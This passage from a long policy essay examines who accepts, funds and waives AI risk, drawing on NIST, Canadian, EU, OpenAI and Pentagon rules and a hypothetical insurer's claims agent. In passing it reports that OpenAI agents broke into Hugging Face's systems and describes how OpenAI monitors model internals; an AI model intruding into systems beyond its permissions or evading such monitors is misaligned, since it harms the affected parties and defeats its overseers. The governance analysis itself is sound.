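US federal agencies have a different scheme for their information systems. NIST defines the authorizing official as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. Staff document the system's safeguards and weaknesses, and this official decides whether it may operate. The official may not delegate that decision. The rules are in NIST Special Publication 800-37, whose current version is Revision 2, from December 2018. According to NIST's answers to common questions, an agency needs a valid authorisation both to start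 a system and to keep it running. An official who lets an authorisation lapse has therefore stopped the system, at least on paper.

At CMS, the agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes, the chief information officer is the authorizing official, who judges whether security and privacy risks, including those from suppliers, are acceptable. An AI agent that wrongly refuses treatment might pass this review if its data were secure. An organisation that reuses a security procedure for AI therefore has to add wrong decisions to the risks the official considers, or find someone else to accept that risk.

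The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers federal systems that make or support decisions about people's rights, benefits or other interests, and sorts them into four levels by likely impact. In the version that took effect in April 2023, Level I and II systems needed no special approval to operate. Level III systems needed approval from the deputy head, a department's most senior civil servant, and Level IV systems needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

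The Government of Canada's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, filled the gap in approval at the lowest levels by having the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme approve systems at Levels I and II. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The table uses the draft's approval levels.

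| Scheme | Lower risks | Higher risks | Highest risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military equipment (2013 rule) | Medium and low: programme manager | Serious: program executive officer level | High: component acquisition executive |
| US federal information systems | Authorizing official | Authorizing official | Authorizing official |
| Canadian automated decisions (2024 draft) | Levels I and II: assistant deputy minister | Level III: deputy head | Level IV: Treasury Board |

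Canadian departments determine a project's level with a questionnaire, completed at the start of design and again before launch. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards and consultation, worth up to 77. If a project scores at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points, the tool reduces its risk score by 15 per cent. A score above 25 per cent of the maximum puts the project in Level II, above 50 per cent in Level III, and above 75 per cent in Level IV.

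Small differences in the answers can therefore change who signs. A project with 90 risk points scores 53 per cent, which is Level III. With 62 safeguard points, its score falls to 45 per cent, and the decision moves from the deputy head down to the assistant deputy minister. With 61, it gets no discount. The discount can keep any project with up to about 88 per cent of the risk points below Level IV, so it does not go to the ministers.

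The instructions also tell staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A team that knows little about its system can therefore get a lower level and a more junior approver, when its lack of knowledge should lead to a higher level and a more senior one. The Secretariat reduces this problem by requiring departments to publish the results, so outsiders can at least look for implausible answers, and to review and approve the assessment again on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

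### What the AI frameworks ask of executives

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, is much less specific than NIST's security rules. Under Govern 2.3, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Under other parts of the guide, the organisation decides whether a system should go ahead and documents the risks that remain for its buyers and users. The guide doesn't set risk levels or specify who must approve a system, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. The insurer's chief executive could satisfy Govern 2.3 with a general statement of responsibility, even if nobody signed off on putting the claims agent into use.

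The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for frontier developers. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, from July 2025, covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. Companies that sign the chapter must explain in their safety frameworks how they will judge whether such a risk is acceptable. They set risk tiers in advance, for example by what a model can do, and allow a safety margin because their tests may miss something. They may continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risks again.

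Under the chapter, companies also divide responsibility for these risks. A board committee or a similar independent body oversees the work, executives own particular risks, and others check that the process functions. An executive who supports and monitors the process, such as a chief risk officer, should not also run research or product development, so that the person watching the risk is not the person who gains most from a launch.

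But the companies write their own acceptance criteria, and the chapter doesn't specify how senior the person who applies them must be. Each developer has to decide this itself, as Anthropic does with its rule about who approves its risk reports. The Code is stricter than NIST's guide about when a company may proceed, but it is less specific than the Pentagon about who must sign.

### How six small risks become a large one

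Now suppose that over a year the same insurer proposes six smaller AI systems. They sort incoming claims, flag possible fraud, value damaged cars, answer customers' questions, handle complaints and set renewal prices. Each has an expected harm of £0.9 million a year. Since this is below £1 million, one executive can approve each system alone, and does. Together the systems have an expected harm of £5.4 million a year, and only the board may accept more than £5 million. The directors have never seen any of the systems, even though everyone has followed the rules.

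This can happen unintentionally when different departments propose systems in different months. A manager who expected resistance from the executive committee could also do it deliberately, splitting one large project into several small ones by product or region and taking each to a friendly executive.

The insurer can prevent both by keeping a register of its AI systems with a running total of the accepted harm. The second system would bring the total to £1.8 million and go to the executive committee. The sixth would raise it from £4.5 million to £5.4 million and go to the board. The drawback is that the directors would be reviewing whichever system came last, which might be the most useful of the six. It may be better for the board to give each executive a yearly allowance covering all their systems and to review the whole list once or twice a year.

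Adding up the figures still understates the danger if the systems share a weakness. All six might run on the same vendor's model, so one bad update could damage them all. They might also depend on the same handlers. If each team assumes that 40 handlers will check its system's output, and the insurer has only 40 handlers, most of that checking won't happen. Federal security rules address a similar problem. CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the relevant NIST entry, requires agencies to assign a senior official to authorise the safeguards that several systems share. The official for each system must then accept the use of those safeguards before the system starts operating. At the insurer, one person could track how much checking the teams are counting on the handlers to do.

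### People who never agreed to the risk

The £4 million of harm from the claims agent falls on customers. The insurer gains at first, because it keeps payments that it owes. If the risk staff had counted only the insurer's own losses, and one in ten wrongly refused customers had complained and won £2,000 each, the figure would have been £400,000, low enough for a single executive to approve. An agent that made complaining harder would have looked even safer. Approval limits therefore have to be based on harm to everyone affected, whether or not the company ever pays for it.

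Customers at least chose the insurer, though few would know its error rate. A cyclist hit by an insured driver may have to claim on the driver's policy without having had any say in who handles the claim or how. It is a little odd to say that an executive "accepts" the cyclist's risk, because people normally accept risks to themselves and impose risks on others. The federal rules are odd in the same way, since the authorizing official at CMS judges whether risks to individuals, other organisations and the whole country are acceptable. That official acts under public law and ultimately answers to an elected government, whereas an executive at an insurer or a frontier developer answers to a board and, usually through it, to shareholders.

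The military rule gives some of the people at risk a say, because the users' representative can withhold agreement. That person represents the troops who operate the equipment, but not civilians who live near a test range. An insurer could similarly require its executive committee to get the agreement of a claimants' representative, perhaps a consumer advocate from outside the company, before accepting a large risk to claimants. No AI framework discussed here gives outsiders such a right.

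A company could not ask everyone affected for consent. Drivers impose small risks on pedestrians every day without asking, and a rule that let any claimant veto an insurer's AI agent would also block an agent that made fewer mistakes than human handlers. The case for going ahead without consent is reasonably good when the harm is small, the same people benefit from the system, and the company can put mistakes right. The insurer can tell claimants that an AI agent decided their case, offer them a quick review by a person, and pay interest when the agent was wrong. These arguments get weaker as harm becomes harder to repair, and they fail almost completely for a frontier developer whose model might help someone carry out a deadly attack, because the developer could not compensate the people killed.

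### Rare disasters and expected loss

Expected harm is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. It is a good guide to frequent mistakes, because 2,000 wrongful refusals a year will produce a bill close to the estimate, but it can be badly misleading for rare events. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a faulty update makes the agent refuse all 60,000 claims after a major storm, and that the handlers are too busy to correct it. At £2,000 each, the harm would be £120 million. The expected harm is only £0.6 million a year, so a single executive could accept it under the insurer's limits. Adding the routine errors brings the total to £4.6 million, which still would not go to the board.

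The average also doesn't show what such an event would be like. Thousands of families might be without a habitable home at once, and the insurer might be unable to fix its mistakes for months. The £2,000 figure would probably be far too low, because it comes from scattered refusals in ordinary weeks.

Nobody could check the 1 in 200 figure by watching the system, either. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, ten years without a disaster would rule out only yearly probabilities above about 26 per cent. To show that the yearly probability is below 1 in 20,000, the insurer would need about 60,000 years without a disaster. Estimates this small come from models and judgement, and the people who make them may have missed the way the system will fail.

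Schemes that use broad categories of risk still have some of the same problem. MIL-STD-882E puts any accident that could kill at least one person in its worst severity category, so an accident that kills one person gets the same severity rating as one that kills thousands. If engineers also judge the accident "improbable", the risk is only medium, and the programme manager may accept it. In Canada's scoring, severity alone is similarly not enough to put a system in the top level. The questions about a system's impact and the type of decision carry at most 60 of the 169 points, so a system with the worst possible answers to all of them and no points elsewhere would score 36 per cent, which is Level II. A real system of that kind would probably also score points for its data and algorithm.

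A simple fix is to add a limit on the worst plausible single event. The insurer might refer to the board every system that could cause more than £50 million of harm at once, whatever the probability. But almost any system can cause a disaster in some imagined scenario, so the insurer would have to define "plausible", and directors might see too many cases. Still, this limit is harder to get round than one that depends on a tiny probability.

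The problem is worse for frontier developers because the possible harm is larger and past accidents offer little guidance. The tiers in the EU's Code help because a developer can test whether a model is capable of something dangerous without first estimating how often anyone would use it that way. Someone must still decide where to set the boundaries between tiers.

### A record with a name on it

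Risk acceptance has to leave a record, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose what it should contain. The record would list the decider, the people who provided the evidence, anyone who challenged the plan in advance and what the challenge was. It would also include whether the company could still halt or reverse the decision and, later, the outcome. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the project going ahead. If the decider overrides a warning, the record shows the decider's name and a written reason. A record for the claims agent might look like this, with people's names beside the job titles.

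| Entry | The insurer's record |
|---|---|
| Use | The agent decides 400,000 household and travel claims a year, and handlers re-check the refusals. |
| Residual risk | About 2,000 wrongful refusals a year, costing customers £4 million. |
| Evidence | The claims quality team tested 12,000 past claims. |
| Challenge | The head of complaints objects, before the decision, that the test included no claims from a major storm. |
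| Reply | The chief operating officer agrees. Handlers will decide all storm claims until the agent passes a separate test. |
| Decision | The chief operating officer approves the agent with the executive committee's agreement, on condition that the insurer keeps its present number of handlers. |
| Stopping and undoing | Handlers can take over within a day, and the insurer can reopen any refused claim. |
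| Review | In six months, or as soon as the vendor changes the model. |

The challenge here changed the decision, so the agent would no longer handle the £120 million storm. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that change after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of systems a company stops. They also warn that staff may add the challenge to the file after the decision. The file would then show that someone had heard an objection, even though it came too late to affect the decision. A dated entry that nobody can edit later would help prevent this.

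The full record would go to an independent supervisor, and the public would get a summary of who decided, whether anyone had objected and what happened. The supervisor would keep objectors' names private so that junior staff could object without being punished. Most companies have no such supervisor. At the insurer, the internal auditors or a board committee could read the records instead, though they would be less independent.

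Holding one person accountable can make them a scapegoat for a shared failure. Suppose the agent does much more harm than the record predicted. The vendor had overstated its accuracy, the quality team had tested the wrong mix of claims, and the finance chief had cut the handlers' posts. If the press and the regulator then talk only about the chief operating officer, the others learn nothing, and the next agent may fail in the same way. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this risk for complex failures. They want reviewers to judge the decision on the information available at the time, and to look at the institution as well as the individual. This is hard to do because reviewers already know the outcome.

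A good record can reduce this problem by naming who made each estimate and who must keep each condition, while leaving the decision to one person. For example, the finance chief's name would appear next to the number of handlers, so readers could see that a later cut was that person's choice. Naming people can also encourage the excess caution that critics of personal liability fear, which Rosenbacke and colleagues compare to a surgeon keeping his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

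The proposal is untested. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may gain if companies adopt it. Its parts are familiar from medicine, aviation and audit, where people routinely sign for consequential decisions, but their experience doesn't show how well a signature works when software makes thousands of decisions a day.

One proposal for AI agents is to make the review date binding. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. In the vendor's survey that found unapproved agents at most organisations, only one in five had a process for retiring agents. If the executive who approved a claims agent changed jobs and everyone forgot the review, the agent would stop on its expiry date instead of continuing to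 run, and the insurer would need enough handlers to take the claims back.

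## Who controls the money and the purchase of AI systems?

The British insurer's executive committee approved the claims agent on condition that the insurer kept its present number of handlers, whom it must pay every year. Suppose that 40 handlers, at a total cost of £1.6 million a year, re-check the 80,000 claims the agent refuses annually and reverse 6,000 of the 8,000 wrongful refusals. If the finance chief halved their number and the remaining 20 could re-check only half the refusals, they would reverse about 3,000, leaving about 5,000 customers without money they are owed. The cut would save the insurer £0.8 million but cost its customers another £6 million, bringing the total harm to £10 million, twice the most that the executive committee may accept.

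The chief operating officer who signed the approval is still accountable for the result but cannot hire anyone. An executive in that position can ask for money or try to stop the agent, and stopping it gets harder as the business depends on it more.

### Spending, safeguards and contracts

Control over money covers three decisions: approving spending on an AI system; reserving money, staff and computing power exclusively for its safeguards; and signing contracts that bind the organisation to a vendor. At the insurer, a finance committee might approve £6 million for the agent without reserving any of it for handlers, and a purchasing manager might sign a five-year contract before anyone notices the gap.

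A reserve works best when it grows with the system. If the insurer sets aside a fixed £1.6 million and the agent's refusals rise to 100,000 a year, each handler has a quarter more to check. A rule of one handler for every 2,000 refusals would automatically raise the number of handlers to 50. The budget holder should also need the risk owner's consent to reduce the reserve, or it will be the first thing cut in a bad year.

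### Two OpenAI figures of 20 per cent

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Researchers cannot run experiments on large models without compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips), so a compute allocation matters as much to them as a cash budget.

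Six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, so the account is one-sided, but Leike's public statement supports it.

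The pledge was also hard to enforce because nobody had defined it. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. The announcement said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the company could have counted other teams' work towards the pledge. The pledge covered only the compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would amount to 2 per cent of it.

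The team relied instead on the influence of its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder. Five sources told Kahn that the team had more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove the chief executive. Another source said the compute shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team had to ask executives for compute that the company had publicly promised.

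OpenAI published another figure of 20 per cent in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and it had expanded its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference (running a model to produce output) being monitored. For every 100 hours of chip time that a monitored model uses, OpenAI therefore needs about 20 more to watch it, although the amount varies a lot between workloads. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the insurer could not assume that watching its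 claims agent would take the same share of compute.

The 2023 pledge promised research a share of a fixed stock of compute, whereas monitoring is a running cost that rises with use. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. Anyone planning such a run therefore has to budget for the monitor too. That makes monitoring harder to underfund than a research team that has to ask for chips every quarter, though OpenAI's managers wrote the requirement and could relax it.

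### A legal duty to set the budget

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes a financial firm's management body responsible for funding safeguards. Article 5, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 5*, gives this body "the ultimate responsibility" for managing the firm's technology risk. According to The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.5*, it must also set and periodically review the budget for digital resilience, including staff awareness and skills. The same body approves the firm's tolerance for technology risk. Directors who promise their supervisor that systems will rarely fail must therefore also decide how much to spend on keeping that promise, and they cannot easily blame the finance chief for a shortage.

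The law's budget duty names no amount and concerns technology that breaks down or comes under attack. An AI claims agent could run all year without interruption and still wrongly refuse thousands of customers. An EU insurer could therefore probably meet the duty without paying any claims handlers to re-check refusals. Its board could close that gap by setting the handlers' budget at the meeting where it sets the limit on wrongful refusals.

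### What a buyer can secure before signing

A company that buys an AI system usually remains legally responsible for what the system does, while the vendor controls its design and updates. *Managing AI Risk* (2026), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes this mismatch as the main structural issue for boards. The buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract, so whoever can refuse to sign has real power over the system's safety.

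US federal agencies have unusually detailed rules for buying AI. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers most federal purchases of AI outside intelligence and national security. In December 2025, a second memorandum, M-26-04, added rules on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. The Pentagon's contract terms for those rules give vendors 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

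The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many other agencies, has also written a contract clause for language models, effective 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the final terms. A draft also required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. The table compares these rules with terms the insurer might ask for.

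| Contract term | US federal rules | What the insurer might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before purchase | Agencies test the systems on offer as far as practicable (M-25-22). | A test on 12,000 past claims that the vendor has never seen |
| Audit | The agency can evaluate the system regularly, and the vendor gives it access and time (M-25-22). | A new test every quarter, and access to the agent's logs |
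| Incident notice | 72 hours (draft GSA clause) | 24 hours for any fault that may have caused refusals |
| Notice of model changes | Agencies should consider asking for notice of new AI features (M-25-22). Vendors report harmful material changes within seven days (GSA clause). | 30 days' warning, and the right to keep the old model meanwhile |
| Suspension | The government may suspend use at any time (GSA clause). | Suspension on the same day, with no fee while the agent is off |
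| Exit | Terms on moving data and models, sharing knowledge and transparent pricing (M-25-22) | Claim records in a usable format, and a capped exit fee |

When agencies run their own evaluations under M-25-22, they must choose the test data themselves. The data should resemble what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it, because a vendor that has seen the test can tune its product to pass. Such a test gives a buyer more evidence than the written assurance TSB had from its supplier.

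The federal terms are weakest on model changes. M-25-22 only encourages agencies to make vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the old one if it falls short. Under the GSA clause, a vendor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards or performance, so the report may come after the change. In those seven days, the insurer's agent would decide about 7,700 claims. The vendor is also the first to judge whether a change is "material". Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved by the final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice.

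The right to suspend became stronger during drafting. The June draft would have let the government suspend a model only until the vendor had dealt with its performance problems, but the final clause has no such limit. A buyer can use this right only if it can manage without the system. An insurer that has dismissed its handlers, or that owes the vendor £2 million a year whether or not the agent runs, will hesitate to suspend it.

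Ending a contract for an AI system can be expensive for an agency even when the vendor is at fault. If the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause caps the vendor's share of the cost of removing the system at 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the vendor would pay at most $1 million, so if removal cost $1.5 million, the agency would have to pay the other $500,000. The cap probably makes vendors more willing to bid, but it also gives the agency a reason to keep a system that has failed.

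A government can insist on terms such as audit rights and notice of changes more easily than a medium-sized company offered a large vendor's standard contract. A company that cannot get these terms can still buy the system for a less risky use, such as sorting incoming claims.

### AI that nobody decided to buy

Suppose an update to the insurer's document software adds a button that summarises claim files. The feature is free, so it triggers no spending limit, and the existing contract covers it. The handlers start reading the summaries instead of the files, so the insurer's main safeguard against one AI system now depends on another that nobody has tested.

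Cleary Gottlieb warns that vendors often build other companies' AI into their services without telling customers, and that adding AI to an existing service may not trigger a new risk review. M-25-22 leaves part of this gap open by exempting common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses that do not involve AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs*, the GSA clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools but exempts products in which the language model is incidental to the main purpose. The summary button could therefore be either covered or exempt.

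Some exemption makes sense because no agency could review every spell-checker. But these exemptions are based on the product, even though the risk depends on how it is used. The same AI feature is harmless when used for a staff newsletter but risky when used for a refused claim. The insurer could turn new AI features off by default and let department heads quickly approve them for minor uses. Any use that affects a customer's claim would need a full review, whatever the feature's price.

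Contractors may also use AI without the buyer's knowledge. An outside surveyor might have a chatbot write the damage reports that the insurer relies on to refuse claims. Under M-25-22, agencies must consider whether to make vendors disclose such use. Spending controls also miss employees who open free accounts, and more employees will do so if buying a small tool takes three months.

### Releasing the money in stages

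With staged funding, a project gets its next payment only after someone outside it has accepted evidence named in advance. The insurer might divide its £6 million like this:

| Stage | Money released | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past claims | £0.5 million | After re-checking, no more than 0.5 per cent of 12,000 claims wrongly refused |
| Trial on 20,000 new claims | £1.5 million | The same error rate in the trial, a passed test on storm claims, and 40 handlers in post |
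| Full use | £4 million | None, but the review date still applies |

The chief risk officer, whose bonus does not depend on the launch, must accept the evidence in writing before the finance team pays. Most approval processes let a project continue unless someone objects, but here the project gets no money unless the officer acts. The insurer must also set the pass marks before the tests begin. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about reviews of frontier models, and compare it to medical trials, in which researchers register in advance what will count as success.

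Staged funding fails if the organisation has already committed itself in other ways. A five-year contract signed during the first stage would make the later decisions almost meaningless, so the vendor's contract has to let the insurer leave after each stage. The head of claims might also find the money in another budget. And once the insurer has spent £2 million, refusing the last £4 million can look wasteful, even though that first £2 million is gone either way.

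By the insurer's figures, each month of delay also costs customers about £200,000, because handlers working alone cause £2.4 million more harm a year than the agent would with its safeguards. The officer who withholds the money should have to give a reason and set a date for the next decision.

A frontier developer can release compute in the same way. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement how much evidence would be enough, and the decision to proceed remained with the company. Legislatures are further removed from the projects they fund. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that legislatures attach conditions to funding for military AI, such as a requirement to state who can stop a system.

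### Who should pay the people who check?

The insurer's claims quality team tests the agent. If the head of claims operations sets the team's budget, the team could lose its funding over a bad result. The board's risk committee could set the budget instead, much as NASA funds its technical authority separately from the projects that authority checks. Board committees, including OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, also need their own staff.

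The simplest way to fund outside checks on a frontier developer is for the developer to pay. The developer can start at once, without waiting for a law or for its rivals, and it controls the access that the checkers need. But it can also end the contract of a team whose findings it dislikes. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars before both firms collapsed. Companies still pay their own auditors, and most audits do not end that way. However, auditors have legal duties and professional standards that AI evaluators mostly lack.

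Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a pooled fund instead. Every participating developer would contribute, and an independent body would run the fund and pay the checkers, so no developer would pay its own. The New York clearing house is a partial precedent. Its member banks agreed to inspections before the United States had a central bank, and the clearing house could suspend or expel members that failed.

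A pooled fund weakens the link between a finding and a payment but does not remove it. Suppose one developer contributes £40 million of the fund's £100 million annual income. It could still withdraw that money after an unwelcome report. The checkers would also depend on developers for access and, often, for recruits. The proposed body does not exist yet, and Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract would bind only the companies that signed it.

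The state could pay the checkers from taxes or from a compulsory levy on developers, as it does for bank supervisors. A developer could not then cut off the money by withdrawing, and the checkers could have legal powers to demand access and give orders. But governments also buy AI, tax its developers and want their own countries to lead, so they may not welcome bad news either. They may also struggle to match the salaries that developers offer. Secure funding also does not guarantee that the checkers will act. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

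A levy seems the best of these options for frontier developers because it is the hardest to escape, but it needs legislation. Until then, developers in a pooled fund could pay several years' contributions in advance, so a company that left after a critical report would not get its money back.

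## Who may grant an exception to the rules?

Suppose the British insurer's head of claims may waive the rule that handlers re-check every refusal, and does so for three busy months a year. Wrongful refusals rise from 2,000 a year to 3,500, and the harm to customers rises from £4 million to £7 million. A single month of waivers would bring the harm to the executive committee's £5 million limit.

The power to waive a rule can therefore matter more than the power to write it. The executive committee set the condition once, after a careful discussion, but the head of claims decides week by week whether it applies, usually in a hurry and with nobody checking the decision.

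### Four ways to depart from a rule

An exception is only one way to depart from a rule, and the others are easier to overlook.

| Departure | At the insurer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One-off exception | The chief risk officer lets the agent pay small storm claims alone for 30 days. | A senior Pentagon official waives the review of one weapon. |
| Standing exemption | Handlers never re-check refusals under £50. | Pentagon rules exempt some defensive weapons from the review altogether. |
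| Unnoticed breach | Tired handlers confirm refusals without opening the file. | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of a joint safety board. |
| Change to the rule | Handlers now re-check one refusal in ten. | Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026. |

Someone has to decide on each exception, so there may be a record of it. A standing exemption needs only one decision, and people may stop noticing it even as the system it covers changes. A breach leaves no record. Changing the rule is the most open option if the organisation announces it, but past departures then no longer look like departures, because what used to need a waiver no longer does.

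Teams can depart from non-binding guidance without requesting an exception, so nobody counts the departures. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 report on ten Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Officials on four of the projects said the project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage. None of the teams needed a waiver, because the tenets come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

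### Waivers in US civilian agencies

US civilian agencies have a formal waiver scheme for AI under Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memorandum requires each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer and follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that refuses disability benefits would normally count as high-impact.

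The required practices include testing before deployment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, according to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, so the deadline fell on 3 April 2026. An agency must stop or pause a high-impact system that does not comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The agency can avoid this if its Chief AI Officer grants a waiver, which can cover one or more of the requirements, according to the legal summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

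The officer must assess the particular system and state in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The first ground would suit an agency that wanted to use a partly tested system to find flooded houses in aerial photographs while people were awaiting rescue. The second is much looser, because almost any delay impedes something and the officer decides what is unacceptable. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB, and publish them with a justification.

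Publication is the scheme's main strength, because an outsider can read the justification and challenge it. The choice of who grants exceptions is weaker. MeriTalk reported that a White House fact sheet recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person who may excuse a system from testing is also supposed to get AI adopted. An officer with both jobs may still refuse a bad request, but will have a stronger incentive to grant it.

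There seems to be no official count of waivers across the government. Even an exact count would be hard to interpret, because an agency with no waivers may be following every practice, or its staff may be skipping some without requesting one.

The waiver process predates M-25-21, as the Biden administration's 2024 guidance also had one, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The main change in 2026 concerned national security systems. In June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems, consistent with M-25-21 to the extent they thought appropriate.

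### Who may skip the review of an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon has had rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force and that tests reflect realistic conditions.

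Exempt weapons include systems that engage only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend a base or a ship by shooting at incoming missiles or other equipment. The department must document that a weapon falls under an exemption before development and again before fielding. This is a useful control because a team could otherwise avoid the review by describing its weapon as defensive.

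A weapon outside the exemptions can still skip the senior review if the deputy secretary of defense grants a waiver. Any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request one "in cases of urgent military need", so a single supporter could seek a waiver even when colleagues were about to refuse approval. The armed services would still have to test the weapon and review its legality under other parts of the directive. But the waiver paragraph does not define urgent need, set an expiry date or require a substitute safeguard.

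Outsiders have never been able to tell how much the waiver matters. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or some had and received waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole that the department kept when it revised the directive. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon later that year. Congress has taken up a provision that would help. It would require the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

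In January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" for AI. The board meets monthly and may waive any requirement not set by statute. Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo lists permissions to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. He described the board's staff as a "SWAT team" inside the under secretary's office, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

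Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so the January memo, read literally, would let the board waive the weapons review too, even without an urgent military need. The memo does not mention the directive, and Hegseth may not have intended this. The under secretary who runs the board also receives monthly progress reports on the department's priority AI projects and is one of the officials who approve autonomous weapons. On that reading, the same office would be pushing projects forward, reviewing them and excusing them from review.

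The 2023 waiver may have changed since, because President Trump's June memorandum also gave the department 90 days to update the directive. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. If the Senate's text became law, the board could no longer waive the review.

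The June memorandum also contains a waiver, with much tighter conditions than the 2023 directive sets for skipping the review of an autonomous weapon. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the ability to switch off an AI system the military relies on. An agency may make an exception for up to a year, with extra oversight and measures to reduce the risk. The agency head must personally report the exception in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

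### The waivers behind the Columbia accident

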